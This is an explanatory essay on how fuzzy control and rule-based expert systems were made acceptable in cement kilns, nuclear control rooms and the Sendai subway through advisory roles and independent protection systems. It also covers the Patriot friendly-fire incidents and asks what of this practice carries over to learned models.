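# How fuzzy control and expert systems were made acceptable in safety-critical engineering, and what carries over to learned models

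## Fuzzy controllers, expert systems and the demands of safety engineering

Between the 1970s and the 1990s, engineers used two artificial intelligence techniques, fuzzy control and rule-based expert systems, in cement kilns, trains, railway signalling, process plants and nuclear reactors. A fuzzy controller blends if-then rules according to how far each rule's condition holds, on a scale from 0 to 1. An expert system draws conclusions by applying explicit if-then rules, usually taken from human specialists. To make these techniques acceptable in industries where a wrong command can kill people, engineers limited what the software could command, added independent monitors, tried the software out in stages, proved stability where they could, checked the rules and kept the configuration fixed. Standards bodies advised against some uses.

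Learned models, usually neural networks, now raise the same problem. Their behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data, not from rules written by people. How much of the older practice still applies depends on how fuzzy controllers and expert systems worked and what safety engineers wanted from them.

### How a fuzzy controller works

In ordinary set theory, a value is either in a set or outside it. Fuzzy sets, which Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1965, allow partial membership. A membership function gives every value a degree between 0 and 1, so a water level 8 cm below target can be "slightly low" to a high degree and "very low" to a small one. This degree is not a probability. Assilian's *Artificial Intelligence in the Control of Real Dynamic Systems* (1974) explains that probability concerns doubt about whether something belongs to a sharply bounded set, while fuzziness lies in the boundary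 itself. An operator who knows the water level to the millimetre may still find "low" a matter of degree.

Take a tank whose controller holds the level by opening an inlet valve, with two rules:

- If the level error is small, open the valve by 2%.
- If the level error is large, open the valve by 10%.

Suppose "small" holds fully at an error of 5 cm and fades evenly to nothing at 15 cm, while "large" rises from nothing to 1 over the same range. An error of 8 cm is then small to degree 0.7 and large to degree 0.3. Each rule fires, as engineers put it, to the degree that its condition holds. The last step, defuzzification, turns the partly firing rules into one command. A common way is to weight each action by its degree:

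(0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 10%) ÷ (0.7 + 0.3) = 4.4%

At 9 cm, the degrees become 0.6 and 0.4 and the valve opens by 5.2%. A conventional pair of rules with a cut-off at 10 cm would hold the valve at 2% up to the cut-off and then switch it abruptly to 10%.

Most real rules combine several measurements. The usual convention gives "A and B" the smaller of the two degrees, "A or B" the larger, and "not A" one minus the degree of A. UNIDO's *Kiln Control* (1980), a seminar paper from the Danish kiln builder F.L. Smidth, works through a case with two inputs: the free lime in the cement clinker, which is high when the kiln burns too cool, and the trend in the torque of the motor that turns the kiln. Three conditions for each input make nine possible situations, each with its own fuel correction. In the example the lime is high to degree 0.85 and the torque is steady to degree 0.75, so "high and steady"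 holds to degree 0.75 and contributes three quarters of its correction of 150 litres an hour. Two other situations hold slightly and add a little more. The total comes to an extra 148 litres an hour. (The kiln method adds the weighted actions without dividing by the sum of the degrees. In the tank example the degrees sum to 1, so both methods give 4.4%.)

Defuzzification can be done in other ways, and the choice changes the command. Often the action is itself a fuzzy set, such as "a medium reduction", that covers a range of values. Assilian's controller capped each action's curve at the degree to which its rule fired, overlaid the curves and took the highest peak. With the tank rules, that method gives about 2% instead of 4.4%, and the jump at 10 cm comes back. F.L. Smidth later used the point that divides the combined area under the curves in half. *Method of controlling a rotary kiln during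 start-up* (Ostergaard and Gadeberg, 1990) illustrates this with three rules for the oxygen in a kiln's exhaust gas. A reading of 1.21% is "OK" to degree 0.99 and "low" to degree 0.42, and the controller cuts the coal feed by 0.105 tonnes an hour. Only the rules read like English, but anyone who wants to know what a fuzzy controller will do also has to examine the membership functions and the arithmetic.

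### How an expert system works

An expert system stores its rules in a rule base, separate from the inference engine, the program that applies them. A working memory holds the facts of the current case. Whenever those facts satisfy a rule's condition, the inference engine adds the rule's conclusion to the working memory and checks the rules again.

Consider a cooling-water pump and these rules:

- If the motor is running and the flow is near zero, the pump is not delivering.
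- If the pump is not delivering and the suction pressure is low, the suction line is blocked.
- If the suction line is blocked and the standby pump has its own line, advise starting the standby pump.

The plant's instruments show a running motor, almost no flow and low suction pressure, and the plant data show a standby pump with a separate line. No single fact is enough to recommend the standby pump. In forward chaining, the engine derives "not delivering" from the facts, uses that to derive "blocked", and uses that to produce the advice. In backward chaining, the engine starts from a suspected conclusion, such as a blocked line, and looks for the facts that would establish it.

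The chain also serves as an explanation, because the program can print the rules it used. But an error in one rule can spread through the chain. If low suction pressure can also come from a failed sensor, the second rule is wrong, and so is every conclusion the engine builds on it. A simple fuzzy controller evaluates all its rules at once instead of chaining them, so a bad rule spoils the output only where that rule fires.

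### From a model steam engine to cement kilns

Fuzzy control grew out of a failed experiment in machine learning. At Queen Mary College in London, Assilian worked with Ebrahim Mamdani on a model steam engine, using a small computer to regulate boiler pressure through the heater and engine speed through the throttle. The original plan was for controllers to learn the task from a human operator, but they learned slowly and badly. Assilian concluded that the operator needed a way to tell the machine what to do in words, and turned to Zadeh's fuzzy sets.

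The resulting controller took four inputs, the errors in pressure and speed and the change in each. When Assilian ran the first rules, written from an imagined operator's point of view, the pressure rose well but fluctuated around its target. A log of which rules had fired pointed mainly to a rule that prescribed no action when the pressure was slightly off target and drifting slowly. After one round of corrections, the controller had 15 rules for the heater and 9 for the throttle, and Assilian judged its performance comparable to that of a conventional digital controller.

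Industry was interested in fuzzy control mainly for plants that are hard to model, rather than for steam engines. P.J. King and Mamdani made the case in *Discrete Systems and Fuzzy Reasoning*, a workshop volume edited by Mamdani and Gaines (1976). Blast furnaces, cement kilns and batch reactors behave non-linearly, change over time and are hard to measure well. Mathematical models of them are approximate and need heavy computation, yet experienced operators often run such plants better than automatic systems do, and can describe their methods as rules of thumb. A fuzzy controller would capture that skill without a mathematical model of the plant. Engineers at Hitachi reasoned the same way about train drivers. *A Fuzzy Control for Train Automatic Stop Control* (Yasunobu, Miyamoto and Ihara, 2002), the English version of a 1983 paper, turned drivers' accounts of their braking into a handful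 of rules, an approach that later ran on the Sendai subway.

The same workshop volume describes an early industrial test. In September and October 1975, G.A. Carter and M.J. Hague of British Steel let a fuzzy controller set the water added to iron ore mix at a plant on Teesside. It reduced the variation in the mix's permeability to air by 40% compared with manual control. The plant's existing two-term controller, a standard industrial type, reduced it by 33% in a similar trial. On another day the fuzzy controller reduced it by 23% before tuning and 38% after, and the conventional controller's results ranged from 20% to 40%. The trial showed that fuzzy control worked on a noisy, non-linear plant, but not that it worked better than conventional control.

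Cement kilns offered a stronger case for fuzzy control because conventional methods had largely failed there. Ostergaard and Gadeberg recall that attempts since the mid-1960s to control kilns from mathematical models gave disappointing results and never reached the market. At F.L. Smidth, Lauritz Holmblad and Jens-Jørgen Østergaard applied Mamdani's method to rules that, according to Jantzen's *Fuzzy Supervisory Control* (1998), came from a 1972 textbook for kiln operators. The textbook listed combinations of burning-zone temperature, oxygen and back-end temperature, with the action for each. If the first two are normal and the back end is cold, for example, the operator should speed up the exhaust fan and add fuel. When all three are normal, the book prescribes no action but warns, "do not get overconfident, and keep all conditions under close observation." The actions translate readily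 into fuzzy rules, but the warning does not, so a human operator still had to supply that vigilance.

The sources date the first kiln trials slightly differently. Lee (1990), in *Fuzzy Logic in Control Systems*, lists Østergaard's kiln work under 1977, while *Intelligent control system of an industrial lime kiln process* puts the first experiments at a cement plant in 1978. By late 1980 a few kilns were running experimentally under fuzzy control, and UNIDO's paper reported that the computer was no better than an experienced operator but relieved the operator of dull routine. F.L. Smidth began selling the system that year. A decade later the vendor's own engineers reported that fuzzy controllers were usually in control 85 to 90% of the time, a figure that refers to more or less steady operation. Operators still started the kiln by hand and switched to the fuzzy controller when production had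 reached 70 to 100% of normal.

According to the same lime-kiln paper, the first rule-based expert system for kiln control followed in 1982. Haspel (1992), in *ABB-LINKman Classic Controls Cement Kiln Like an Expert*, describes a commercial rule-based system that grew out of work at the cement maker Blue Circle and by then ran in 42 plants. Nuclear engineers turned to expert systems after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island showed how badly operators needed help understanding a plant in trouble. Ruan (1997), in *Fuzzy Logic in Nuclear Engineering*, surveys the alarm-sorting and fault-diagnosis programs that researchers were building in response, and notes that the industry's strict safety rules slowed the introduction of such methods.

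### What safety engineers ask of a controller

Matching a good operator shows that a kiln controller performs well, but safety engineers start from the hazard, a potential source of harm such as a tank of acid that can overflow or a train approaching an occupied track. For each hazard they look for a safe state, a condition in which the hazard is absent, such as a closed inlet valve or a stopped train. A safety function, such as emergency braking or reactor shutdown, reaches or keeps the safe state when the hazard arises. The protection system is the equipment, separate from the ordinary controller, that carries out safety functions. In the tank example it might be a float switch that closes a second valve when the level gets too high, whatever the fuzzy controller is doing. Some machines, such as aircraft in flight, have no safe state close at hand because they cannot stop where they are,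 as a train can.

IEC 61508, the general international standard in this field, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) for how dependable a safety function must be. For a function that rarely has to act, the level limits the average probability that it fails when needed. For one that acts often or continuously, the level limits the rate of dangerous failures. The standard also discourages some uses of AI.

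| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour, frequent or continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

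If the tank's ordinary controller lets the liquid rise too far once a year, a SIL 2 overflow trip will miss such an event on average once every 100 to 1,000 years. The SIL applies to the safety function, so a controller does not qualify for one by regulating smoothly.

For worn-out parts, safety is largely a matter of counting failures, as the figures in the table suggest. Relays stick and memory chips fail at random moments, but engineers can estimate how often, and duplication helps. If a float switch is stuck 1% of the time, two switches that fail independently are both stuck 0.01% of the time. Design faults cause what the standards call systematic failures. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) reproduces the official definition, which says that such a failure follows deterministically from a cause and can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing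 process or the like. If a rule base lacks a necessary rule, every computer running it will go wrong on the same input, so adding more copies doesn't help.

Engineers guard against design faults with a written specification, reviews, analysis, tests, and sometimes a second channel that another team has designed differently. Much of this work is called verification and validation (V&V), which means checking that a system meets its specification and that the specification meets the real need. IEC 61508 calls for more demanding methods as the SIL rises. Rules and network weights do not wear out, so any fault in them, rather than in the hardware that runs them, is a design fault. These defences are therefore the most important ones for fuzzy controllers, expert systems and learned models.

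### Four differences from a learned model

Those defences apply differently to the old and new techniques. Ladkin holds that ordinary V&V mostly works for software built on symbolic AI, which includes expert systems, but mostly does not work for software built on machine learning, because the methods in IEC 61508 do not handle a "black box" whose inner workings are hard to analyse. Four more specific differences underlie this broad conclusion.

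When the steam engine's pressure wandered, Assilian could find the responsible rule in the fuzzy controller and rewrite it. People also shape a learned model, through the data, the network's design and the training procedure, but nobody writes its responses one by one, so there is no single rule to correct. Assilian met this difficulty in 1974, when he used the fuzzy controller to train two learning controllers. Where the fuzzy controller cut the heat slightly to avoid overshooting the target pressure, the learning controllers added heat. Assilian warned that the percentage of wrong answers gave little idea of how harmful such a mistake could be. The distinction between written and learned controllers is not perfectly sharp, since Ruan describes a self-tuning fuzzy controller that adjusted some of its own numbers but left the operators' rules unchanged.

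A fuzzy controller can have few enough rules for one person to read in an afternoon. The oxygen example has three and the steam engine had 24. Tong, Beck and Latten (1979), in *Fuzzy Control of the Activated Sludge Wastewater Treatment Process*, wrote 20 for a sewage works and could plot the activity of individual rules over 25 simulated days. Ruan reports that one designer in nuclear work saw a real chance of verifying a fuzzy controller because it needed so few rules. Assilian estimated that an imaginary plant with 100 inputs and 100 outputs would need 20,000 membership grades for a fuzzy controller and 1,000,000 weights for a learning one. The comparison favours the fuzzy controller because it leaves out the rules, which would also multiply on such a plant. Today's large language models have billions of parameters, and reading them one by one would tell a reviewer very little.

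**The kind of input.** Assilian's computer sorted each error into 14 steps and each change of error into 13. In the simpler version of the controller, the heater rules used one error and one change of error, giving 182 possible situations, and Assilian could print a chart showing which rule governed each. All four inputs together give 33,124 combinations, few enough for a computer to try every one. By contrast, the number of possible grey-scale pictures of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has more than 24,000 digits. No test programme covers a meaningful share of these pictures, or of possible free-text inputs. Not all the old systems had as few input combinations as Assilian's, though. The sewage controller had nine inputs, and Tong and colleagues acknowledged that its rules did not cover every possible state of the plant.

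An engineer can specify that a valve must close above a certain level and check any controller against that requirement, but nobody can specify, in terms of pixels, what makes an image a picture of a pedestrian. Ladkin calls a domain vague when its questions lack determinate answers, and observes that neural networks are used to model vague domains, sometimes very accurately. The lack of a specification matters when the model is inaccurate. In 2018 an experimental Uber car killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The sensors had detected her, but in the last five seconds the software kept changing its classification of what they had detected. Fuzzy controllers had a milder form of this problem. "Run the kiln as a good operator would" is hardly a specification either, but the limits that kept the kiln safe were temperatures and pressures that anyone could state.

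A learned model may differ from a fuzzy controller on only some of the four points. In the early 2000s NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter with a neural network in its flight controls, partly to help the pilot keep control after losing some of the aircraft's control surfaces. Ladkin explains that in designs of this type, the network receives the same sensor readings as the conventional controller, and engineers can say what the aircraft should do when the pilot moves the stick. The network had few inputs and a clear goal, but it had no rules that engineers could read. To verify such networks, engineers ran many randomly varied simulations across the range of flight conditions.

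## Expert systems that advised an operator

The simplest way to limit an expert system's authority was to give it no control over the plant. An advisory system recommends an action, the operator decides whether to take it, and the plant stays safe even if the operator ignores the recommendation. *Computerization of Nuclear Power Plant Emergency Operating Procedures* (O'Hara, Higgins and Stubler) gives the example of a computer that tells the operator to start Pump A but does not start it.

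Automatic action with a human veto also keeps a person involved, but the pump starts if the operator does nothing, whereas a recommendation leaves it off until the operator starts it. The veto therefore protects the plant only if the operator notices every bad command in time.

Following an expert system's advice can be dangerous even if operators can safely ignore it. A reactor's protection system will shut the reactor down regardless of what the expert system displays, but a crew acting on bad advice can switch off equipment the reactor needs.

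Nuclear specialists accepted expert systems largely as advisers. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Use of Expert Systems in Nuclear Safety* (1990) records a 1988 meeting at the agency, where participants ruled out giving an expert system "a superior role to a human". They expected the proven approaches to nuclear safety to remain unchanged. They recommended that, for the immediate future, programs built on probabilistic risk studies advise on operations rather than control the plant directly, though they thought small rule-based controllers were worth investigating.

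### Alarm analysis and procedure tracking after Three Mile Island

The Three Mile Island accident, which partly melted the core of a reactor in Pennsylvania, prompted much of this work. The President's Commission that investigated it found that more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes and that the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. It also found that the plant's architect-engineer, Burns and Roe, had recognised this danger during design but never resolved it.

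Alarm analysis uses rules to rank the alarms. If a pump has stopped, for example, the program can move the low-flow alarm downstream down the list because the stopped pump caused it. Ruan describes an expert system that ranked active alarms in this way and showed them on a diagram of the plant. Its developers demonstrated it on a simulation of the Three Mile Island accident. The specialists at the IAEA meeting rated alarm analysis as highly beneficial but hard to achieve, and gave low ratings to every application that depended critically on validating the software.

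Procedure tracking addressed a different difficulty, the awkwardness of using emergency procedures on paper. After the accident, the industry had introduced procedures based on symptoms, which let a crew restore safety functions such as core cooling without first diagnosing what had gone wrong. O'Hara and colleagues describe how operators using the paper versions looped through steps, read cautions that did not apply and handled several documents while watching the plant.

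A procedure tracker took over much of the bookkeeping. EPRI, the research institute of the US electricity industry, developed one whose version for boiling water reactors had 601 rules and took in 380 plant readings, updated every 8 seconds. It suggested emergency procedures based on these readings and recorded the steps the operators took. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a computerised procedure can also check whether a step's condition holds, monitor steps that remain in force while the crew moves on, and show a caution only when it applies.

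Suppose a procedure tells the crew to cool the reactor by no more than 55 degrees an hour. With a paper procedure, someone reads the temperatures, works out the rate and compares it with the limit. A computerised procedure does the arithmetic, shows that the rate is within the limit and displays the next action, such as releasing steam. In an advisory system, the operator still has to open the steam valves.

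### Testing whether the human stayed in control

*Expert systems and nuclear safety*, a 1990 conference paper on work by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and EPRI, states that validation tests of such programs should establish that the human "retains the locus of control", meaning that the operator still makes the decisions. Designers could compare a tracker's rules with the paper procedure, but that comparison could not show how a crew would behave when using the tracker. To find that out, they used person-in-the-loop tests, in which operators worked with the program, usually on a plant simulator. *Testing an expert system* (Spurgin, Orvis and colleagues, 1988) describes experiments that measured how control room crews responded to simulated accidents with and without EPRI's tracker.

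An adviser could give no wrong advice and still fail to improve operators' performance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Response tree evaluation* reports a 1983 experiment in which 28 reactor operators had to stop a temperature rise in a simulated reactor by lining up a piping system to inject coolant. The aid being tested, a response tree, set out the combinations of working equipment that could bring the plant to a safe state. The experiment showed no improvement in the operators' performance with the aid.

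Computerised procedures did better on the whole. In the studies that O'Hara and colleagues reviewed, operators generally worked faster with them, made fewer errors in moving between steps and had a lower mental workload. But many of the studies gave too little detail to support general conclusions, and the better documented ones may have had weaknesses in their methods. Risk analyses gave mixed results, and a poorly implemented system could make operators less reliable. O'Hara and colleagues also said it was an open research problem how to monitor a crew's performance when the crew and the computer disagree.

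Cases where the crew and the expert system disagree show which of them is in control. When the advice is right, a crew that evaluates it acts the same way as one that simply obeys it, so comparing average performance cannot distinguish the two.

Crews from Beznau, a Swiss nuclear plant, received some unplanned wrong advice while training on a new computerised procedure system. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Integrating Digital and Conventional Human-System Interfaces*, published in 2002, describes three simulator exercises in which this happened, and in all three the crew overrode the system. In one, the cooling limit was 55 degrees an hour. The computer averaged the rate over the past hour, found it acceptable and recommended releasing steam. The operators at the control boards saw from the recent trend that the rate was above 60 degrees an hour, and they knew that emergency coolant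 was already cooling the reactor quickly. The crew discussed the advice and refused it.

Another crew ended up in the wrong emergency procedure because of a failed sensor. They realised they were in the wrong one when they reached a step to inject boron, which slows the nuclear reaction, and they left the procedure after checking other readings. The shift supervisor may have accidentally entered it by pressing what looked like the button for the next step.

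However, the instructor said that other crews, outside the observed training sessions, had followed the cooling advice in the same situation, and thought they were wrong to do so. The three successes in training therefore show that crews can overrule such a system, but not how often they do.

### Why a person's decision might make wrong advice harmless

The argument for giving an expert system an advisory role depends on the operator having time to consider the advice, having information from other sources, being able to recognize when the advice is wrong, and then refusing it. If any of these conditions fails, the operator may carry out wrong advice in the plant.

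In the cooling case all four held. The crew talked the matter over, had trend displays and panel instruments to consult, understood what the emergency coolant was doing and were willing to overrule the computer. In another Beznau exercise, the shift supervisor relied on the procedure display and had no independent information. The board operators spotted a broken steam line early and closed the valves that isolated it, but did not tell the supervisor. By the time the computerised procedure checked for a break, everything looked normal, so the supervisor never learned that one had happened. The shift engineer arrived later and worked it out from the alarm history and the panels.

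### The Patriot friendly-fire incidents of 2003

Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, is a harder test of the argument. It used rules to classify targets automatically, but it was not an expert system in the narrow sense, and its role was never purely advisory. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, described Patriot's operating protocol in the 2003 Iraq war as "largely automatic". In the best-documented incident, however, a crew had to decide whether to act on the computer's classification.

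On 22 March 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado over Kuwait as it returned to base, killing both men aboard. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. In a second incident, Patriot classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and destroyed it, killing the pilot. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units in the Iraq War, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft.

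A reactor crew can ignore an advisory system because the reactor also has a protection system. The Patriot crew had no such backup when their display showed a missile coming straight at them. If the missile had been real, ignoring it could have killed them.

The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire on the Tornado. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed if they had waited. But their training taught Patriot crews to react quickly and engage early, which discouraged them from using even that minute.

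The crew also lacked independent information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the airspace. Their main check was an electronic query called identification friend or foe (IFF), to which a friendly aircraft replies automatically. The Tornado did not reply, probably because its IFF equipment had lost power without warning the aircrew. The computer had already used the missing reply in classifying the aircraft as a missile, so the same fault produced both the wrong classification and its apparent confirmation. A second type of IFF might have helped, but nobody had loaded its codes into the battery's equipment.

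The British inquiry found that the crew had completed their training, but that it concentrated on generic threats and not on spotting false alarms. Hawley, who worked on the Army's study of human performance, criticises the Army for emphasising routine drills in training and for often putting inexperienced people in key positions. Operational tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but this was never included in the crews' training or procedures. The Army's board of inquiry said that the system was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

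Patriot crews had learned to trust the system rather than disagree with it. Hawley describes an organisational culture of "trusting the system without question", which had grown stronger after Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War. The result was automation bias, an unwarranted reliance on what a machine recommends. Hawley traces this bias to earlier choices by designers, trainers and commanders rather than blaming the operators. Over 25 years, added automation had gradually moved operators from controlling the system to supervising it, while training and doctrine failed to keep up.

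The inquiries did not establish how much each weakness contributed. The Defense Science Board noted that the data were often too thin to establish exact causes, and two incidents cannot show how often crews rightly held their fire. Even a classifier with a low error rate could be dangerous, because aircraft far outnumbered missiles. By the board's figures, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while only nine ballistic missiles threatened the areas Patriot was defending. If Patriot had misclassified one sortie in 10,000, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside nine real ones. Crews would have needed a sound basis for doubting an alarm, even though the system was almost always right about individual aircraft.

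The Defense Science Board called for more operator control, supported by changes to the software, displays and training. These changes matter as much as the control, because the crew that fired on the Tornado already had the authority to hold fire but had little to indicate that they should.

### Learned models as advisers

The advisory role carries over to learned models more easily than many other practices because it does not require readable rules. The speed of events in the plant determines how long an operator has to think, whatever kind of program gives the advice, and a separate protection system works just as well when that program is a neural network. The other premises of the advisory role are harder for learned models to meet.

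A procedure tracker bases its advice on a written procedure that its users also have. At Beznau, one crew was advised to keep emergency coolant running because a reading was not "stable or increasing". They knew the reading was falling slightly only because the plant was cooling down, which the criterion did not allow for. They stopped the injection, ready to restart it if necessary. A learned model's advice need not follow from any document the crew can consult. A language model can give reasons, but they are more output from the same model, whereas an expert system's printout lists the rules it applied. Operators can still check the advice against their instruments, but only if the plant keeps the instruments and the crew keeps watching them.

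Competence is also harder to teach with a learned model. Patriot's testers knew of a specific weakness that crews could have practised against, but when a learned model has too many possible inputs to test, any list of its known weaknesses will be incomplete. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission observes that procedures apply where the right course of action is generally known. A language model will also answer questions about situations that no procedure covers, so people may use it more widely, including where the operator has the least to check its answers against.

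A more accurate model may even make operators less used to disagreeing with it. If an adviser makes ten recommendations a shift and one in a thousand is wrong, an operator sees a wrong one about once in 100 shifts, too rarely to stay in practice. Deliberately wrong advice in simulator training would provide that practice and test whether the operator is still in control. The Defense Science Board, quoted by Hawley, similarly recommended training Patriot crews on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises".

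The European Union's AI Act makes part of this argument a legal duty. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and disregard or override its output. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a minimum time for deciding whether to follow the output or expressly requires a general source of information independent of the system. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in electricity supply, so whether the duty covers an advisory system in a control room depends partly on whether that system counts as a safety component.

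The duty does not apply yet, because an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 extended the deadlines for high-risk systems, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's list, and Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. One reason for the delay was to have technical standards ready first, so that companies could turn the legal requirements into working procedures.

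## Fuzzy control kept apart from the protection system

Unlike a system that advises an operator about a cooling pump, a fuzzy controller that drives a train has to act by itself, because nobody can approve its brake commands ten times a second. Engineers made this acceptable by keeping the controller separate from an independent protection system, built by conventional methods, that enforces the safety limits and overrides the controller when it exceeds them. The fuzzy controller runs the process for comfort and efficiency within those limits. Engineers then don't have to prove that the fuzzy rules always produce good commands, only that a bad command cannot push the train or plant past the limits.

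The best-known example is the subway in Sendai, in northern Japan. Hitachi put the fuzzy rules in the automatic train operation (ATO), the system that drives the train. Japanese railways enforce speed limits with a separate system, automatic train control (ATC), which engineers elsewhere call automatic train protection (Matsumoto, Kon and colleagues, 2001, *Advanced Signaling Systems Based on Transmission Technology for High-density Traffic*). Hitachi's engineers treated the two differently well before they took up fuzzy control. *地下鉄における列車制御システム* (1976), a Hitachi article on subway control, states that ATC and signals have to be fail-safe, so that a fault leads to a safe state, whereas ATO only has to be reliable.

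### How the controller chose a brake notch

Hitachi's earlier automatic train operation (ATO) system, on the Sapporo subway, used PID control, a standard method that here made corrections based on the gap between the train's speed and a target speed curve, the gap's accumulated total and its rate of change. According to Hirota, in *Industrial Applications and Education on Fuzzy Systems in Japan*, tuning could not make this system drive as well as skilled drivers, and the engineers concluded that the drivers did better because they looked ahead.

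A train is hard to stop precisely. Yasunobu and colleagues assumed that the brakes could be up to 30% stronger or weaker than nominal. The wheel sensor gave one pulse per centimetre, so over a tenth of a second it could measure speed only to the nearest 0.36 km/h.

Their method, predictive fuzzy control, put the expected result of an action into the rule itself. A typical rule was to keep the present brake setting, or notch, if doing so would stop the train well. Every 100 milliseconds the controller predicted where the train would stop under each candidate notch. It also measured comfort by the time since the last brake change, and checked whether the train had reached the point where braking should begin, since braking early lengthens the journey. It scored each rule on these measures, took the lowest score as the rule's overall score, and applied the notch from the rule with the highest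 overall score. It did not blend the actions of different rules, as the tank controller described earlier did.

The scoring favoured leaving the brake alone. The rule for keeping the notch got full marks if the predicted stop lay within the permitted error. Beyond that, its score was the permitted error divided by the predicted error. A rule for changing the notch scored the permitted error divided by the sum of the permitted and predicted errors, so it got full marks only for a perfect stop. Here is an invented case late in a stop, with a permitted error of 10 cm and a brake that has been steady for several seconds:

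| Action | Predicted stop | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the notch | 20 cm too far | 10 ÷ 20 = 0.50 |
| Brake one notch harder | 5 cm short | 10 ÷ (10 + 5) = 0.67 |
| Brake one notch softer | 50 cm too far | 10 ÷ (10 + 50) = 0.17 |

The controller braked one notch harder. If keeping the same notch had led to an error of only 12 cm, the rule for keeping it would have scored 0.83, and the controller would have stayed at that notch despite the slightly worse stop. For one second after any notch change, the comfort score for another change was zero. It then rose to 1, more slowly after a larger change.

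To make its predictions, the controller needed to know the actual strength of the brakes. Once the notch had stayed the same for about two seconds, it calculated the actual deceleration from the distance travelled, much as a driver learns how a train responds.

In 1983 Yasunobu and colleagues compared fuzzy control with PID control on a simulated 129-tonne subway train with nine brake notches. They tested both on level track and slight slopes, with the brakes at nominal strength and at 30% above and below it. The fuzzy controller changed notches half as often as PID control and stopped within about 10 cm of the target. PID control followed a fixed speed pattern better, even with disturbances, but the engineers did not consider this important for driving a train. However, the fuzzy controller did best on the measures that its rules directly optimised.

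Hitachi later simulated a whole line, modelled on the subway of an unnamed "S city". *鉄道車両用制御エレクトロニクスの動向* (大村, 秋山 and 小野関, 1986) reports that in one direction the standard deviation of the stopping error was 5.4 cm with fuzzy control and 11.6 cm with PID control. In the other direction it was 7.1 cm and 10.7 cm, and the worst fuzzy stop was 25 cm out. The fuzzy controller used only 2 to 3% less energy than the PID controller, with almost identical running times.

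### Into service in Sendai

The line opened on 15 July 1987, according to its operator, the Sendai City Transportation Bureau. Two secondary sources give different dates. The Japan Subway Association lists June 1987, and *Fuzzy Logic Workshop* (Togai, 1990), a set of slides from a fuzzy logic company, lists 1986.

Despite the controller's fame, there is little published evidence of how well it worked in service. Hirota mentions a successful field test in Sapporo but gives no measurements. *仙台市地下鉄の鉄道トータルシステム* (佐藤, 大島 and colleagues, 1988), an account by the operator and Hitachi, reports better comfort, stopping accuracy and energy use, also without figures. In slides, Togai credits the system with three times better stopping accuracy and 10% lower power use, several times the energy saving Hitachi found in its own simulation. In *Reducing Travel Energy Costs for a Subway Train via Fuzzy Logic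 Controls*, Khanbaghi and Malhame (1994) simulated two fuzzy controllers for the Montreal subway. One saved practically no energy and the other saved 6%.

佐藤 and colleagues write that the fuzzy controller drove from one station to the next under the "backup" of ATC, and the operator, the Sendai City Transportation Bureau, still lists ATC and ATO as separate equipment. Conventional ATC uses no fuzzy rules. An electrical circuit in the rails detects whether a train occupies a section of track. Equipment beside the line works out a permitted speed for the train behind and transmits it through the rails. On board, as 大村 and colleagues explain, a dedicated chip compares that speed with the signal from a speed generator, a wheel-driven sensor, and commands the brakes.

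Approval was slow even though the fuzzy controller was separate from the protection system. According to Hirota, nearly eight years passed between the start of the project and regular service, much of it because officials were cautious about the new technique. In *Lotfi Visions Part 2*, an interview by Woehr, Zadeh said that regulators had required 300,000 simulations and 2,000 real runs before certifying the system. Togai gives the same number of simulations but 3,000 runs without passengers.

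The mathematician William Kahan, who joined the same interview, objected that engineers can break conventional control software into modules and test each against its specification, but can do little with a fuzzy program except try all the inputs and judge the outputs. Zadeh replied that fuzzy rules act like weighted votes, so one bad rule need not spoil the result. In Sendai, the quality of the ride depended on who was right, but the speed limits did not, because ATC enforced them whatever the fuzzy rules produced.

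The same division suits expert systems. *Energy-saving Train Control System* (Yoshimoto, Hiroishi and colleagues, 2009) describes a Mitsubishi Electric ATO that drives with an expert system modelled on veteran drivers, while ATC keeps the train safe.

### What has to be true for separation to work

Separating the fuzzy controller from the protection system assumes that the protection system is independent of the controller, that it measures the variables that matter for safety, that a safe state exists and the protection system can reach it in time, and that the controller does not trigger the protection system too often.

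In Hitachi's design, the fuzzy controller and the ATC occupied two halves of one cabinet. The fuzzy controller took the ATC signal as an input, which is harmless as long as the controller cannot change the signal. A shared sensor is more dangerous because one fault can affect both systems. The diagram of Sendai's on-board equipment labels only one speed generator, which suggests that both systems used it. If a shared generator gave too low a speed, the fuzzy controller would drive too fast and the ATC would not detect the excess speed. Hitachi's ATC chip could detect a broken wire to the generator, but a wrong setting for the wheel diameter would produce a false speed that looked plausible.

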